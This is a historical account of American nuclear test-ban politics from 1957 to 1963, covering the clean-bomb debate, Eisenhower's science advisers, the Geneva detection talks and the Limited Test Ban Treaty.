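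That autumn Eisenhower told the Japanese prime minister that stopping tests without inspection or limits on weapons production would be a dangerous sacrifice. He had offered the same bargain in London, so there is little sign that Teller and Lawrence changed the American negotiating position in 1957. They did give him a more attractive public reason to keep testing while he waited for the Soviets to accept his terms. In October Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting Teller and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower replied that he had seen them because the Joint Committee asked him to, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

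### The case for clean weapons

By February 1958, the Soviet Union had launched its first satellites and the pressure for a test ban had returned. That month Teller took the argument to the public. He and Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who was also a consultant to Livermore, published "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests" in *Life*. The magazine's publisher had apologised to Strauss for Murray's article nine months earlier. Teller and Latter also wrote a book, *Our Nuclear Future*, which argued for the clean bomb, as the article did.

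Four days after the article appeared, F. M. Dearborn, a special assistant to the president, told Eisenhower in *Memorandum to the President* (Dearborn, 1958) that Teller had put the case "brilliantly". He attached a longer paper by John Morse, a naval captain on the AEC's staff, who had already set out much of the argument for Dearborn in January. Together their papers are the fullest defence of the clean bomb from inside the government.

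Morse wrote that fallout from tests might be a small hazard, but fallout from a war fought with existing weapons would be vastly worse, and a test ban would leave those weapons in place. In *Reasons for Further Nuclear Testing* (Morse, 1958), he argued that people in India or Japan might accept the slight risk of more tests if those tests reduced the much greater danger from a nuclear war between other countries. The same argument applied to American allies, who would be living near the battlefield.

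This was a serious point. In March 1958 Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, reported on a war game in which the two sides' bombs totalled 7,000 megatons. He thought such a war might extinguish life on the planet. If half of the bombs' energy came from fission, the fission yield would be 3,500 megatons. If only 5 per cent did, it would be 350 megatons, still enormous but a tenth as much.

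Morse also wanted clean weapons for limited war. He thought the Soviets had in effect banned the bomb for anything short of all-out war by persuading people that using one nuclear weapon would lead to using all of them. With small, clean weapons, the United States could attack an invading army without killing the population it was defending, and its troops could cross the area soon afterwards. Dearborn's attachment said openly that clean weapons would free the country from restraints on answering limited aggression with nuclear weapons, and argued that this was an advantage because the United States could not afford enough conventional forces.

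*Memorandum for Eisenhower From Cutler* added that explosions without fallout could be used peacefully to open harbours, bring water to deserts and release oil from rock. Teller and Strauss had earlier talked about clearing the smog from Los Angeles by blowing a hole in the mountains around the city.

The armed forces were the hardest audience to convince. Morse conceded that the American stockpile contained no clean weapons and that officers showed little interest in them because clean weapons weighed more and used more nuclear material. He replied that development would reduce these disadvantages, as it had for earlier bombs. He also claimed that clean weapons would lose little or no destructive power. The Los Alamos estimate makes this hard to believe for a single bomb of fixed weight, but it could still have been true of war plans that assigned far more explosive power to each target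 than necessary.

### The charge of propaganda

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that Eisenhower was talking "stupidities" and that a clean bomb would still do dirty things. Western critics also objected. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy programme, found it shocking to call a weapon for massacring civilians clean. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, feared that if the United States weakened its position on a test ban, the Soviets could more easily accuse it of insincerity. The *New York Times*, however, thought that a bomb 96 per cent free of fallout would shift the world balance of power towards the West.

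Some of the sharpest criticism came from Los Alamos. In July 1957 the local branch of the Federation of American Scientists, with more than 50 members, sent a statement to Eisenhower and Stassen. The members agreed that testing had to continue until there was a disarmament agreement, and that cleaner bombs were worth developing if there was going to be a nuclear war. But they thought reducing the risk of war mattered far more than improving the weapons, and they regretted that people could take the views of Lawrence, Teller and Mills as an indirect attack on the American proposals in London. The members worked for Livermore's rival, but a test ban would have restricted their own laboratory too.

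The supporters' papers give the propaganda charge some substance. Dearborn wanted to regain the initiative and make Russia look like the threat to humanity. He suggested that Eisenhower go before the United Nations, promise to use only clean weapons once the United States had them, and offer to share the principles behind them with the Soviets. If the Soviets showed no interest, the United States could condemn them for it. In his January memorandum, Morse opposed sharing with the Soviets and described clean technology as a "psychological and political weapon". He also thought a clean bomb should be easy to convert into a dirty one, so that the country could threaten to use either.

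However, Morse and Dearborn seem to have believed in the weapon as well as in its publicity value. They wanted the government to stockpile clean bombs of every size, which would have been an expensive policy if publicity were the only goal, and they were willing to quarrel with the military about it. Dearborn also suggested moving tests underground, which would have reduced fallout whether or not anyone built a clean bomb.

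It is harder to defend Livermore's priorities in the same way. In the spring of 1958 Teller worried most about the W47, the Polaris warhead, a dirty weapon that got most of its energy from fission. He feared that the government would cancel Hardtack before Livermore could test it, so he asked the widow of Mills, who had died in April, to write to Eisenhower in support of the series. She also gave an interview at Teller's request, but refused to appear on a popular television show because she thought it undignified. Teller may well have wanted both the clean bomb and the W47, but the public heard much more about the clean bomb, although a test ban would have stopped both.

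The deeper disagreement was about whether fear of fallout helped prevent nuclear war. Morse thought it did not, and that fallout would only make such a war more terrible. But if this fear was helping to keep limited wars from becoming nuclear, a clean bomb could save lives in each nuclear war and still make such wars more likely. Nobody had the evidence to settle this, and Morse's argument about removing restraints gave the critics some reason to worry.

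### The demonstration shot

The invitation Eisenhower announced in July 1957 became a plan to explode a clean bomb in front of foreign observers during the Hardtack test series. After the government announced the series in September, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the General Manager by the Director of Military Application* examined ways to do this.

Livermore's plan shows that the clean bomb was far from a practical weapon. The device weighed ten tons. Its designers intended to put it on a barge at Bikini, surrounded by shields of lead and boron-treated paraffin to keep its neutrons from making the seawater radioactive. The shielding would have made the demonstration cleaner than using the same bomb in a war.

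By early 1958 the AEC's staff had failed to find a graceful way to withdraw from the demonstration and had drafted a paper recommending that the government simply announce its withdrawal. The commissioners did not act on it. On 12 February Strauss asked the staff to reconsider whether the test was feasible, and Mills told them it was still possible, according to the Atomic Energy Commission. Two days later the question went back to Lawrence, Teller and Mills.

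The delay hurt Strauss politically. Senator Clinton Anderson, a member of the Joint Committee, said on television that if the AEC really believed its chairman's claims, it would hold some clean bomb tests. In early May, Strauss in effect called him a liar, and Anderson replied on the Senate floor that Strauss was "the modern apostle of McCarthyism". The demonstration never took place.

### Teller's standing in 1958

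On 12 April 1958 the *Buffalo Evening News* ran the headline "Dr. Teller's Influence with Ike Wanes after Error on 'Clean Bomb'". A headline is weak evidence of what a president thought of an adviser, and Teller's position outside the White House was improving, since he had just become director of Livermore. But other events that year were consistent with the report, including the government's decision that summer to send Lawrence, but not Teller, to technical talks with the Soviets.

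Lawrence had always been less rigid than Teller about negotiations. He had led a group that studied inspection for Stassen, and in 1956 he told Stassen that more exchange with Russia might produce better intelligence than a limited inspection system. Teller had said at an earlier meeting that he was unhappy with any agreement that began with the word "don't".

By June 1958 Dulles had more control over testing policy than Strauss did. Eisenhower approved plans for underground tests in Nevada that autumn, but told Strauss that the approval was not final unless Dulles agreed. Dulles agreed on the condition that the plans left the government free to accept a suspension of testing after the Pacific series, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). He also recommended announcing that the United States was ready to suspend tests under inspection.

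Teller's proposals could still reach senior officials. That summer he and Libby wrote a paper proposing limits on testing, and John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the AEC, discussed it with Dulles. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of official documents, records that Dulles "reacts negatively".

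## Eisenhower's science advisers and the testing moratorium, 1957 to 1960

On 29 October 1957, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Isidor Rabi went to the White House to tell Eisenhower about a flaw in Soviet bombs. He spoke for the Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who then worked for the Office of Defense Mobilization. A year later the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, and scientists from the committee had supplied much of the military case for stopping.

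### Rabi's proposal

The committee expected the Soviets to have an intercontinental missile fairly soon, with a warhead that shared a weakness of early American ones. If the United States exploded a 100-kiloton weapon more than 100,000 feet up, within several miles of the incoming warhead, the warhead would start its chain reaction too early and release only a little of its energy. Rabi wanted to build a defence based on this weakness, mainly to protect Strategic Air Command's bombers, with long-range radars at about $10 million a site. The defence would work only until Soviet designers found the flaw. Rabi thought they would certainly find it if they kept testing, so he asked Eisenhower to consider stopping tests at once, according to the State Department record.

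Rabi argued that American instruments would almost certainly detect the hydrogen bomb tests that the Soviets needed to correct the flaw, and that half a dozen inspection stations inside the Soviet Union would give further assurance. Herken points out in the notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb* that Rabi and Fermi had used the same argument about detection in 1949. Rabi had also called the hydrogen bomb evil then, but to Eisenhower he spoke only of military advantage. He said that if both sides kept testing, American weapons would improve but the Soviets would catch up. He called it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped testing before the last Soviet series.

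Eisenhower agreed with much of this. He recalled often saying that a country with a lead should agree to stop so that it could freeze that lead, and in August 1956 he had told Strauss that the United States could accept a test ban because Rabi thought its weapons were superior. But stopping now was politically difficult. He had rejected Stassen's proposal for an early halt, so it would look like a "complete, sudden reversal" to the public and to American allies.

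Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions and said the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Rabi then said it had been a great mistake to accept the views of Teller and Lawrence, who in June had promised Eisenhower a clean bomb. Eisenhower replied that he thought both men were eminent in their field, and everyone in the room agreed. He asked whether the rival groups of scientists respected each other. Rabi answered only that they had known one another for twenty years or more.

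Eisenhower did not agree to the testing halt Rabi wanted. He told the scientists to meet and work out a common view, and he wanted the secretary of state to study the proposal. By the end of the meeting, Rabi was saying that the committee's firm recommendation was the missile defence and that it recommended only a study of a halt.

### A science adviser in the White House

Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had few ways to check what the AEC told him about nuclear weapons. Most people who understood the designs worked for the AEC's laboratories, and the GAC advised the commissioners rather than the president. Even when Eisenhower wanted a figure about the clean bomb explained, he telephoned Strauss, who was promoting the bomb.

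The second Sputnik, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,120 pounds and removed any remaining doubt that Soviet rockets could carry hydrogen bombs across an ocean. That month Eisenhower created an office for a full-time science adviser and appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Eisenhower Library, he also transferred the Science Advisory Committee from the Office of Defense Mobilization. The committee became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who had served on von Neumann's missile committee, succeeded Killian in 1959.

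Killian could take a question to the president without going through the AEC, and his panels could examine secret warhead data. In October 1958 Gordon Gray, who had chaired the board that judged Oppenheimer and was now Eisenhower's national security adviser, proposed that one committee should handle both test suspension and surprise attack. Its members would be Dulles, Killian and the secretary of defense, but not the AEC's chairman, and Dulles agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Mr. Gordon Gray* (1958).

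PSAC's members advised restraint on nuclear testing, but several of them were helping to improve American missiles at the same time. In a summary of its first eighteen months, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed its support for solid-fuel rockets, faster work on missile warning and better defences against submarines. It had also helped to plan Argus, a series of high-altitude nuclear explosions that tested whether the earth's magnetic field would trap electrons for military use. One of its panels, however, concluded that nobody could yet build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements.

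### Bethe's panel

In January 1958 a PSAC panel on disarmament told the National Security Council that nobody had properly studied what each side would lose from a halt in testing, or whether anyone could monitor one. Eisenhower ordered the study, and Hans Bethe chaired the panel that carried it out. Of the nine other members, three came from the weapons laboratories (including Livermore's Harold Brown), five from the Air Force, the Defense Department and the AEC, and one from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), so nobody could fairly call it a panel of test ban supporters.

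The working group's members thought it practical to detect most Soviet and Chinese tests, but only with a large system in both countries. The *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, printed in the State Department's series of official documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, called for about 70 stations, mobile inspection teams and the right to fly over some areas. The system would take about two years to install.

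Small underground explosions were the main problem because they resemble earthquakes. The Soviet Union and China had about 2,500 earth tremors a year above a strength threshold that the government has kept secret. With about 45 well-placed seismic stations, observers could identify 88 per cent of them as earthquakes. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 300, and even then would have trouble finding the right place to drill for radioactive samples.

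The CIA member thought fewer stations would be enough. He argued that an inspection system did not have to catch every test if it made the Soviets afraid to test in secret. A country that needs several tests runs a growing risk of discovery. If each secret test had an even chance of escaping detection, the chance that four would all escape would be one in sixteen.

The panel expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958, but it expected that lead to shrink if testing continued. A bomb of a given weight has a practical limit on its yield, and American designers were already close to that limit in heavy weapons. With indefinite testing, both countries would approach the same limits, and the Soviets would probably improve faster because they had further to go. Rabi had made the same argument, and the laboratories' own estimates now supported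 it.

The panel also gave opponents of a halt some good arguments. The United States needed lighter warheads than the Soviet Union did, because Soviet rockets could carry more weight and American submarines had to fire from about twice as far away. A lead in warheads therefore did not necessarily mean a lead in usable missiles. The members could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage, and they made no recommendation. A later official history, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Summary of Print Volume III*, describes the panel as supporting a suspension, but the panel's report does not support that description.

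Bethe presented the findings to Eisenhower, the cabinet officers and several generals. He remembered that Eisenhower was quite interested, that only Dulles asked questions and that most of the others listened "in stony silence".

PSAC endorsed a test halt, which Bethe's panel had avoided doing. Meeting at an air base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April, it concluded that a halt would keep the United States technically superior for at least several years, while continued testing would not. The members wanted a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after that summer's Hardtack tests. Bethe later told Herken that they did not ask for an earlier halt because the AEC and the Pentagon would never have approved it.

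### The argument of April 1958

Killian defended this conclusion on 26 April, at a meeting Dulles held with four outside disarmament advisers. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed a record of the meeting. Strauss told the advisers that the test issue was a false one, since the danger to humanity lay in nuclear war rather than in tests. He also said the country would need clean warheads for its defensive missiles, because they would explode over American and allied territory. Killian replied that PSAC had studied this, and that firing every warhead in the planned missile defence would not raise radiation to the danger point. He asked whether five more years of testing were worthwhile "just in order to make marginal improvements and to clean up these weapons".

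Donald Quarles, now deputy secretary of defense, returned to the unequal needs of the two countries. Killian replied that the United States would already have a warhead for Polaris. His answer was weaker than it seemed, because the moratorium later kept Livermore from testing a safer core for that warhead, the W47. Quarles and Strauss were right that a halt had military drawbacks, though neither mentioned this one.

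Strauss also predicted that the Soviets would bargain the number of inspection stations down from 70 to 50, then 25, then 10 or fewer. John McCloy, one of the outside advisers, thought even ten stations would be worth having because getting the Soviets to accept inspection would be a political gain.

### A halt that Dulles already wanted

Dulles had proposed a halt to testing before PSAC met in Puerto Rico, so PSAC alone can't be credited with persuading the government to stop. In March 1958, expecting Khrushchev to announce a Soviet suspension within days, Dulles suggested that Eisenhower promise no tests for two years after the coming series, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The Soviets did announce a suspension from 31 March, just after finishing an intensive test series.

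Dulles's reasons were diplomatic. At the April meeting he warned that unless the United States soon showed that it wanted to reduce arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. He asked whether further refinement of nuclear weapons was worth "moral isolation". The *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* records that in August he was still arguing that without "a radical step now" the country would stand alone as a militaristic nation. Eisenhower had wanted to offer a 24-month suspension in August 1957, before PSAC existed, though he tied it to other disarmament measures. The scientists who advised restraint were therefore serving an aim of the president and secretary of state, just as Teller served an aim of the AEC and the Pentagon.

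The science advisers still added technical authority that Dulles lacked. He could say that tests hurt the country abroad, but he had no standing to tell the Joint Chiefs that the country could do without them. When he reviewed the question in April, he first reported PSAC's finding that an inspected halt would serve American interests "on military technical grounds". Strauss and Quarles then had to argue about warheads with someone who had seen the same data.

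That summer, Keeny sent the White House a paper from Killian's office (*Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*). The paper put military advantage first among the reasons for stopping tests and fear of fallout near the end. It noted that even a "clean" bomb exploded at ground level might leave as much radioactivity as a bomb with 20 per cent fission.

Rabi's proposal of October 1957 is a rough comparison. He gave Eisenhower much the same military argument, and nothing happened for months. By the following summer the Soviets had stopped testing, Dulles wanted a response and the laboratories had nearly finished Hardtack. The military argument alone was not enough to produce a halt. Some kind of suspension would probably have come by 1959 even without PSAC, but Eisenhower would have had more trouble ordering it over the objections of the AEC and the Defense Department.

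### Geneva and Lawrence's last months

Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower on 4 April to ask the United States and Britain to stop testing too. Eisenhower complained in his reply about the timing of the Soviet offer but proposed joint technical work on how to monitor a halt, according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. This led to the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Herken traces the idea to Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, rather than to any scientist.

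James Fisk, a PSAC member and the Bell Laboratories physicist who had worried about Teller's giant bomb in 1954, led the American delegation. The National Security Archive lists Lawrence as its leader, but PSAC's own summary lists Fisk. Lawrence was a delegate, as was Robert Bacher, another PSAC member, who later became deputy head of the delegation that negotiated a test ban.

Lawrence and Teller had opposed a test ban the year before, so the other delegates might have expected Lawrence to obstruct. Bethe later said that "Lawrence surprised us" by favouring the meeting with the Russians and being willing to accept a ban. Bacher reported that after a week or two the delegates agreed fully and cordially on everything essential. Chick Hayward, an acquaintance, remembered that Lawrence cared about little except the test ban in this period, because he wanted to talk with the Russians.

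This testimony comes mostly from men who favoured a halt and might have liked to claim Lawrence as a convert. But it fits what he had told Stassen in 1956 about the value of contact with Soviet scientists. The government that invited him was by then looking for a way to stop testing, so his cooperation does not prove he had given up the laboratories' case for testing. He fell ill during the conference and died on 27 August, before the dispute over its findings began.

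The experts agreed that instruments could detect a test by collecting radioactive debris from the air or by recording the sound waves, ground tremors and radio signals it produces. They proposed a network of about 170 control posts and expected it to identify underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more with 80 to 90 per cent confidence.

Eisenhower began preparing to stop testing before their report was ready. On 10 July he told Dulles that he was inclined to have the AEC add any tests it really needed to Hardtack, since a political decision was likely soon, as Greene (1958) noted in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*. In August, Christian Herter of the State Department asked Killian for his opinion of a new testing policy. According to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Killian also attended Eisenhower's discussion of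 when to make the announcement, but no AEC official did.

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished in Geneva, Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to negotiate a permanent end to testing. He offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks began, provided the Soviets did not test either. The laboratories hurried through a second series, Hardtack II, in Nevada that autumn. Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October, and both sides had stopped testing by early November.

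### Strauss's departure and Teller's protest

Strauss had left the AEC at the end of June, after months of public quarrelling with Senator Anderson. Dulles arranged for him to become a special presidential assistant and lead the American delegation to a conference on peaceful atomic energy. The post was honourable but gave him no control over weapons. John McCone, his successor at the AEC, also had doubts about a complete test ban, but he did not resist it as Strauss had.

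Teller visited Strauss on 10 December, convinced that the Geneva negotiations would seriously harm the United States. Strauss (1958) recorded the conversation in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*. Teller complained that Rabi, Bethe and Bacher were "the prime movers of test suspension". He added that they had bitterly opposed the hydrogen bomb and that their advice had been "invariably wrong".

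The charge was partly accurate. Rabi had signed the GAC's minority annex against the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe had refused to join the project in 1949. But a scientist's opinion of the bomb had no bearing on how well seismographs could detect an underground explosion. Teller also made a much better argument. He reminded Strauss that he had told him in July that the American delegation was overestimating what instruments could detect underground. He said he had also sent the delegation a memorandum, which it had disregarded.

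Teller wanted to make a public statement. Strauss, who had brought him into the Oval Office eighteen months earlier, suggested writing to the president instead. Teller thought the White House staff would pass the letter to Killian, the science adviser, and that Eisenhower might get only "a brief and disparaging version". Strauss agreed that this was likely and suggested bypassing Killian by sending the letter through Goodpaster, the staff secretary.

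The visit also showed how the AEC's position had changed. John Morse, the naval captain who had written the case for clean weapons, came to Strauss's office that day and said he was extremely depressed. He said McCone had apparently given up the fight and AEC officials who agreed with him had surrendered weapons policy to the State Department. Teller still had access to senior officials, however. He saw the vice president that afternoon, and a State Department list of documents includes Eisenhower's conversations with Teller and Bradbury about detecting tests.

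### What the underground tests revealed

The Hardtack II explosions gave weaker seismic signals than the Geneva experts had expected. American officials now thought the network could identify explosions with the promised confidence only at 20 kilotons or more, instead of 5. A violator could therefore test a bomb larger than the one that destroyed Hiroshima and have a fair chance of passing it off as an earthquake.

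Teller's technical objection was sound. Bethe's panel had warned in March that nobody knew enough about how a bomb's yield affected its seismic signal, and that ground elsewhere might carry a weaker signal than the ground at the Rainier test site. But the test ban's supporters had become more confident over the summer, and the paper from Killian's office claimed that recent calculations made underground tests considerably harder to hide than scientists had believed.

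Killian recommended that the Defense Department set up a panel of seismologists, and on 5 January 1959 PSAC published a statement based on their conclusions, even though it damaged the policy that PSAC had recommended. Dulles would have preferred to keep the data private and let the Soviets take the blame if the talks failed.

A later and more troubling problem was that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. An underground bomb normally explodes against solid rock, crushing it and sending strong waves through the ground. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a cavity, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls. The rock then bends and springs back instead of breaking, so much less of the energy travels outward as tremors. In March 1959, *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* reported that deliberate concealment could reduce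 the signal by a factor of ten or more, and in theory by much more.

If the seismic signal is roughly proportional to yield, a tenfold reduction would make a 50-kiloton explosion look like 5 kilotons. Killian's seismologists thought that better instruments could restore the network's detection limit to about 5 kilotons, so a country violating a ban could hide tests of up to 50 kilotons. Without the improvements, it could hide tests of up to 200 kilotons. Bethe's panel had estimated that designers of a light thermonuclear warhead needed to test it at about a quarter of its full yield, or 250 kilotons for a one-megaton weapon. A tenfold reduction would therefore not quite have hidden such a test, but the larger reductions possible in theory would have.

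Nobody had tried the method with a nuclear explosion, and the panels expected concealment to be very costly. But the cavity argument was still a serious objection to a ban on all tests, because Killian could no longer give Eisenhower a firm figure for what the Geneva system would detect. He advised the president to consider falling back to a ban on atmospheric tests, which were much easier to monitor, and to extend it as detection improved. He also argued that no monitoring system would ever be foolproof, and that the purpose was to make cheating expensive and risky.

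The laboratories' other warnings held up less well. Bethe's panel had expected weapons groups to deteriorate quickly if their staff believed a testing halt was permanent. Livermore kept hiring throughout the moratorium, although its leaders probably hoped testing would resume.

### Why there was no treaty by 1960

Technical doubts made a treaty harder to reach, but the Soviet position on inspection would have been an obstacle even if the Geneva estimates had been right. Soviet negotiators wanted a veto over inspections and refused to reopen the experts' 1958 conclusions. They suspected the Americans of using the new data as an excuse to abandon the talks. In April 1958 Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, had predicted that the Soviets would never accept what Americans considered adequate inspection.

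The American government could not agree either. McCone wanted to ban only atmospheric tests, while Eisenhower still hoped in early 1959 to ban all tests. That April, Herter, who had just succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, told the negotiators to accept a complete ban if the Soviets dropped the veto and allowed enough inspections, and otherwise to seek an atmospheric ban as a first step. Neither offer succeeded. Technical experts from both sides met again in December but did not reach agreement.

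To get round the problem, Kistiakowsky proposed in January 1960 to ban every test above a measurable seismic strength, with joint research to lower the limit over time. In March the Soviets agreed to discuss a limit at seismic magnitude 4.75, but they wanted both sides to stop smaller tests as well, without inspection. The United States would agree to stop small tests only for a fixed period, linked to the joint research. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a compromise disappeared.

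By that summer even research on detecting tests faced opposition in Congress. The administration wanted to set off old bombs underground to learn how to detect such explosions, and was willing to let the Soviets inspect the devices first. Members of the Joint Committee indicated support on a Friday but withdrew it by Monday, according to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. They feared that voters would think they were giving the Russians something for nothing. Eisenhower complained about the "crazy law" that gave the committee so much power. It was an election year, and Vice President Nixon thought September and October would be the best months politically for the explosions.

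Eisenhower and both of his science advisers wanted a treaty. But he never overruled the officials who rejected any agreement without extensive safeguards, and the advisers' own evidence had strengthened those officials' case. He had been able to suspend tests by his own order, but a treaty needed Soviet consent and Senate approval. Herter called a recess in the Geneva talks late in 1960, when he decided that the Soviets were waiting for the next president. Neither country had resumed testing when John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961.

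## The 1963 test ban treaty and the end of the White House science committee

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had helped recommend the Atlas missile as a member of von Neumann's committee. By the time he reached the White House, he believed that nuclear weapons had no military use except to deter others from using theirs. He thought a hundred bombs, one for each of a hundred cities, would do that if the missiles carrying them could survive an attack. Wiesner advised restraint and was Kennedy's friend, but he did not get his way on the size of the missile force or on nuclear testing.

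### Wiesner under Kennedy

*Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memorandum for the Ford White House that drew on unnamed insiders, says Wiesner had a close, informal relationship with Kennedy that earlier science advisers had lacked with Eisenhower. Wiesner boasted that PSAC's panels gave him better information about Pentagon projects than Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara got from the armed services. The editor of *Science*, Philip Abelson, complained that Wiesner had more power "than any scientist in the peacetime history of this country". But Simmons also reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who had a growing staff, took over some of Wiesner's direct access to the president on national security.

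Wiesner was most successful at opposing weapons that worked badly. Early in 1961 he gave Kennedy a list of projects that had survived because of their political support. The administration cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft, which a PSAC panel had already criticised under Eisenhower, and cut back the B-70, a supersonic bomber with a modest range and a small load. On missile defence, Wiesner chose to have Jack Ruina, who had run a sceptical Pentagon study, brief the president rather than argue the case himself. Wiesner found that he had nothing to add to the briefing.

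Wiesner had less success with Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that worked well. Kennedy had campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, but his administration soon learned that it did not exist. Wiesner wanted to keep to Eisenhower's missile plans because he expected the Soviets to match whatever the United States built. He recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986) that nobody took this idea seriously. He then argued for 200 missiles, and later for 400 with Carl Kaysen, another White House adviser. McNamara chose 1,000. When they pressed him for a reason, he said it was the smallest number he could request without serious political trouble.

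Wiesner had heard rumours that the Air Force wanted 30,000 missiles, and he thought McNamara had listened to the arguments for a smaller force. He was recalling, 25 years later, a debate he had mostly lost, but his account suggests that congressional and public expectations limited what a president's friend could achieve.

### The return to testing

In the summer of 1961, as the Berlin crisis grew, Kennedy asked his science advisers whether the country needed to resume nuclear tests. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, chaired the study. His panel saw no urgent need and expected the United States to keep some technical superiority for a time without testing. It could not say whether the Soviets were testing in secret, so it left the decision to political and military judgment. The Joint Chiefs sharply criticised the report.

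The panel may have helped Kennedy to wait, but it did not persuade him to give up testing. In early August he told the National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", and worried mainly about the reaction at the United Nations. The Soviets broke the moratorium on 1 September, and after their third test Kennedy ordered underground tests in Nevada. The first yielded 2.6 kilotons. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Kennedy had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet test, which the AEC put at 100 kilotons.

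The directors of the weapons laboratories also wanted tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy held off until the spring of 1962, but by December 1961 the technical advice had turned against waiting. American and British experts agreed that the United States was ahead overall, but thought the Soviets could overtake it within two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. The Air Force had meanwhile consulted Teller. He and his associates suggested considering weapons of up to 1,000 megatons, but the idea seems to have gone no further. The advisers who had seen no hurry to test lost the argument, more because of Khrushchev than because of Teller. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

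### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Kennedy still wanted a comprehensive ban, largely to keep China and other countries from developing nuclear weapons. The obstacle was disagreement over how many times a year inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to check whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb.

American negotiators had settled on about 20 visits, enough to check a fifth of the Soviet tremors they expected instruments could not identify. If inspectors chose sites at random, one secret test would have a 20 per cent chance of being visited. If a country carried out five, the chance of a visit to at least one would be 67 per cent, since 1 − 0.8⁵ is about 0.67. With three visits, the usual Soviet offer, that chance would be only about 14 per cent. Intelligence about suspicious digging could improve the inspectors' odds, and the statistician John Tukey worked on ways to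 choose the best sites.

The estimate behind the 20 visits turned out to be wrong. After the Hardtack II tests of 1958, the Air Force office that monitored foreign explosions had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", according to Burr and Montford. The Soviets had rightly challenged the figures, but the office's work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years. Some of the evidence that had damaged the case for a comprehensive ban in 1959 was mistaken, but this did not affect the separate argument that a country could muffle a test in a large cavity.

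Fewer unexplained tremors meant fewer inspections were needed. If there were half as many tremors, 10 inspections would give the same coverage as 20. *Meeting on Nuclear Test Ban* records that in the summer of 1962 Kennedy's officials discussed how far to change their offer in response to "new information". The administration came to regard 8 to 10 inspections as enough, and Kennedy was prepared to consider 6 or even 5. At the end of the year Khrushchev suggested 2 or 3 but would not go higher.

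Scientific work had narrowed the gap between the two sides to a few inspections a year, but political concerns kept them from closing it. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. Kennedy also had to consider the Joint Chiefs, who argued in April 1963 that American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments".

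A ban that left out underground tests avoided the problem because it needed no inspectors. Harold Brown, the former Livermore director who now ran research at the Pentagon, testified that nobody could count on hiding an explosion above one kiloton in the atmosphere. In space, instruments could detect a 10-kiloton test up to 100 million kilometres away. Khrushchev had rejected such a ban until the late spring of 1963. After Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in June, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a text within weeks. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

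In *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger treats the treaty as the culmination of the physicists' efforts for arms control after Sputnik. They had kept arms control under discussion inside the government, but most of them had wanted a comprehensive ban. The treaty was closer to what John McCone, the sceptical AEC chairman, had proposed in early 1959, and to what Killian had suggested as a fallback.

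### Teller and the Senate

The treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Teller told them that signing it had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be "an enormously greater mistake", according to Time's *Defense*. He thought the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 had probably given Khrushchev a "decisive lead", including knowledge of how to defend against missiles, and that Khrushchev now wanted to stop the United States from catching up. He said the Soviets might build a missile defence, renounce the treaty in a day and test the system with 100 to 500 explosions the following week, and that if it worked, "they will have won the world".

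Teller's argument held only if the main difficulties in missile defence were ones that nuclear tests could solve. Brown, who called himself a dear personal friend of Teller's, disagreed. He said the hard problems were finding the incoming warheads early, telling them from decoys, tracking many objects at once and getting close enough to destroy them, most of which had little to do with nuclear tests. The laboratories could develop the defensive warheads with underground tests. Herbert York added that an attacker would keep a large advantage over any defence, so the country should concentrate on making sure its own missiles got through.

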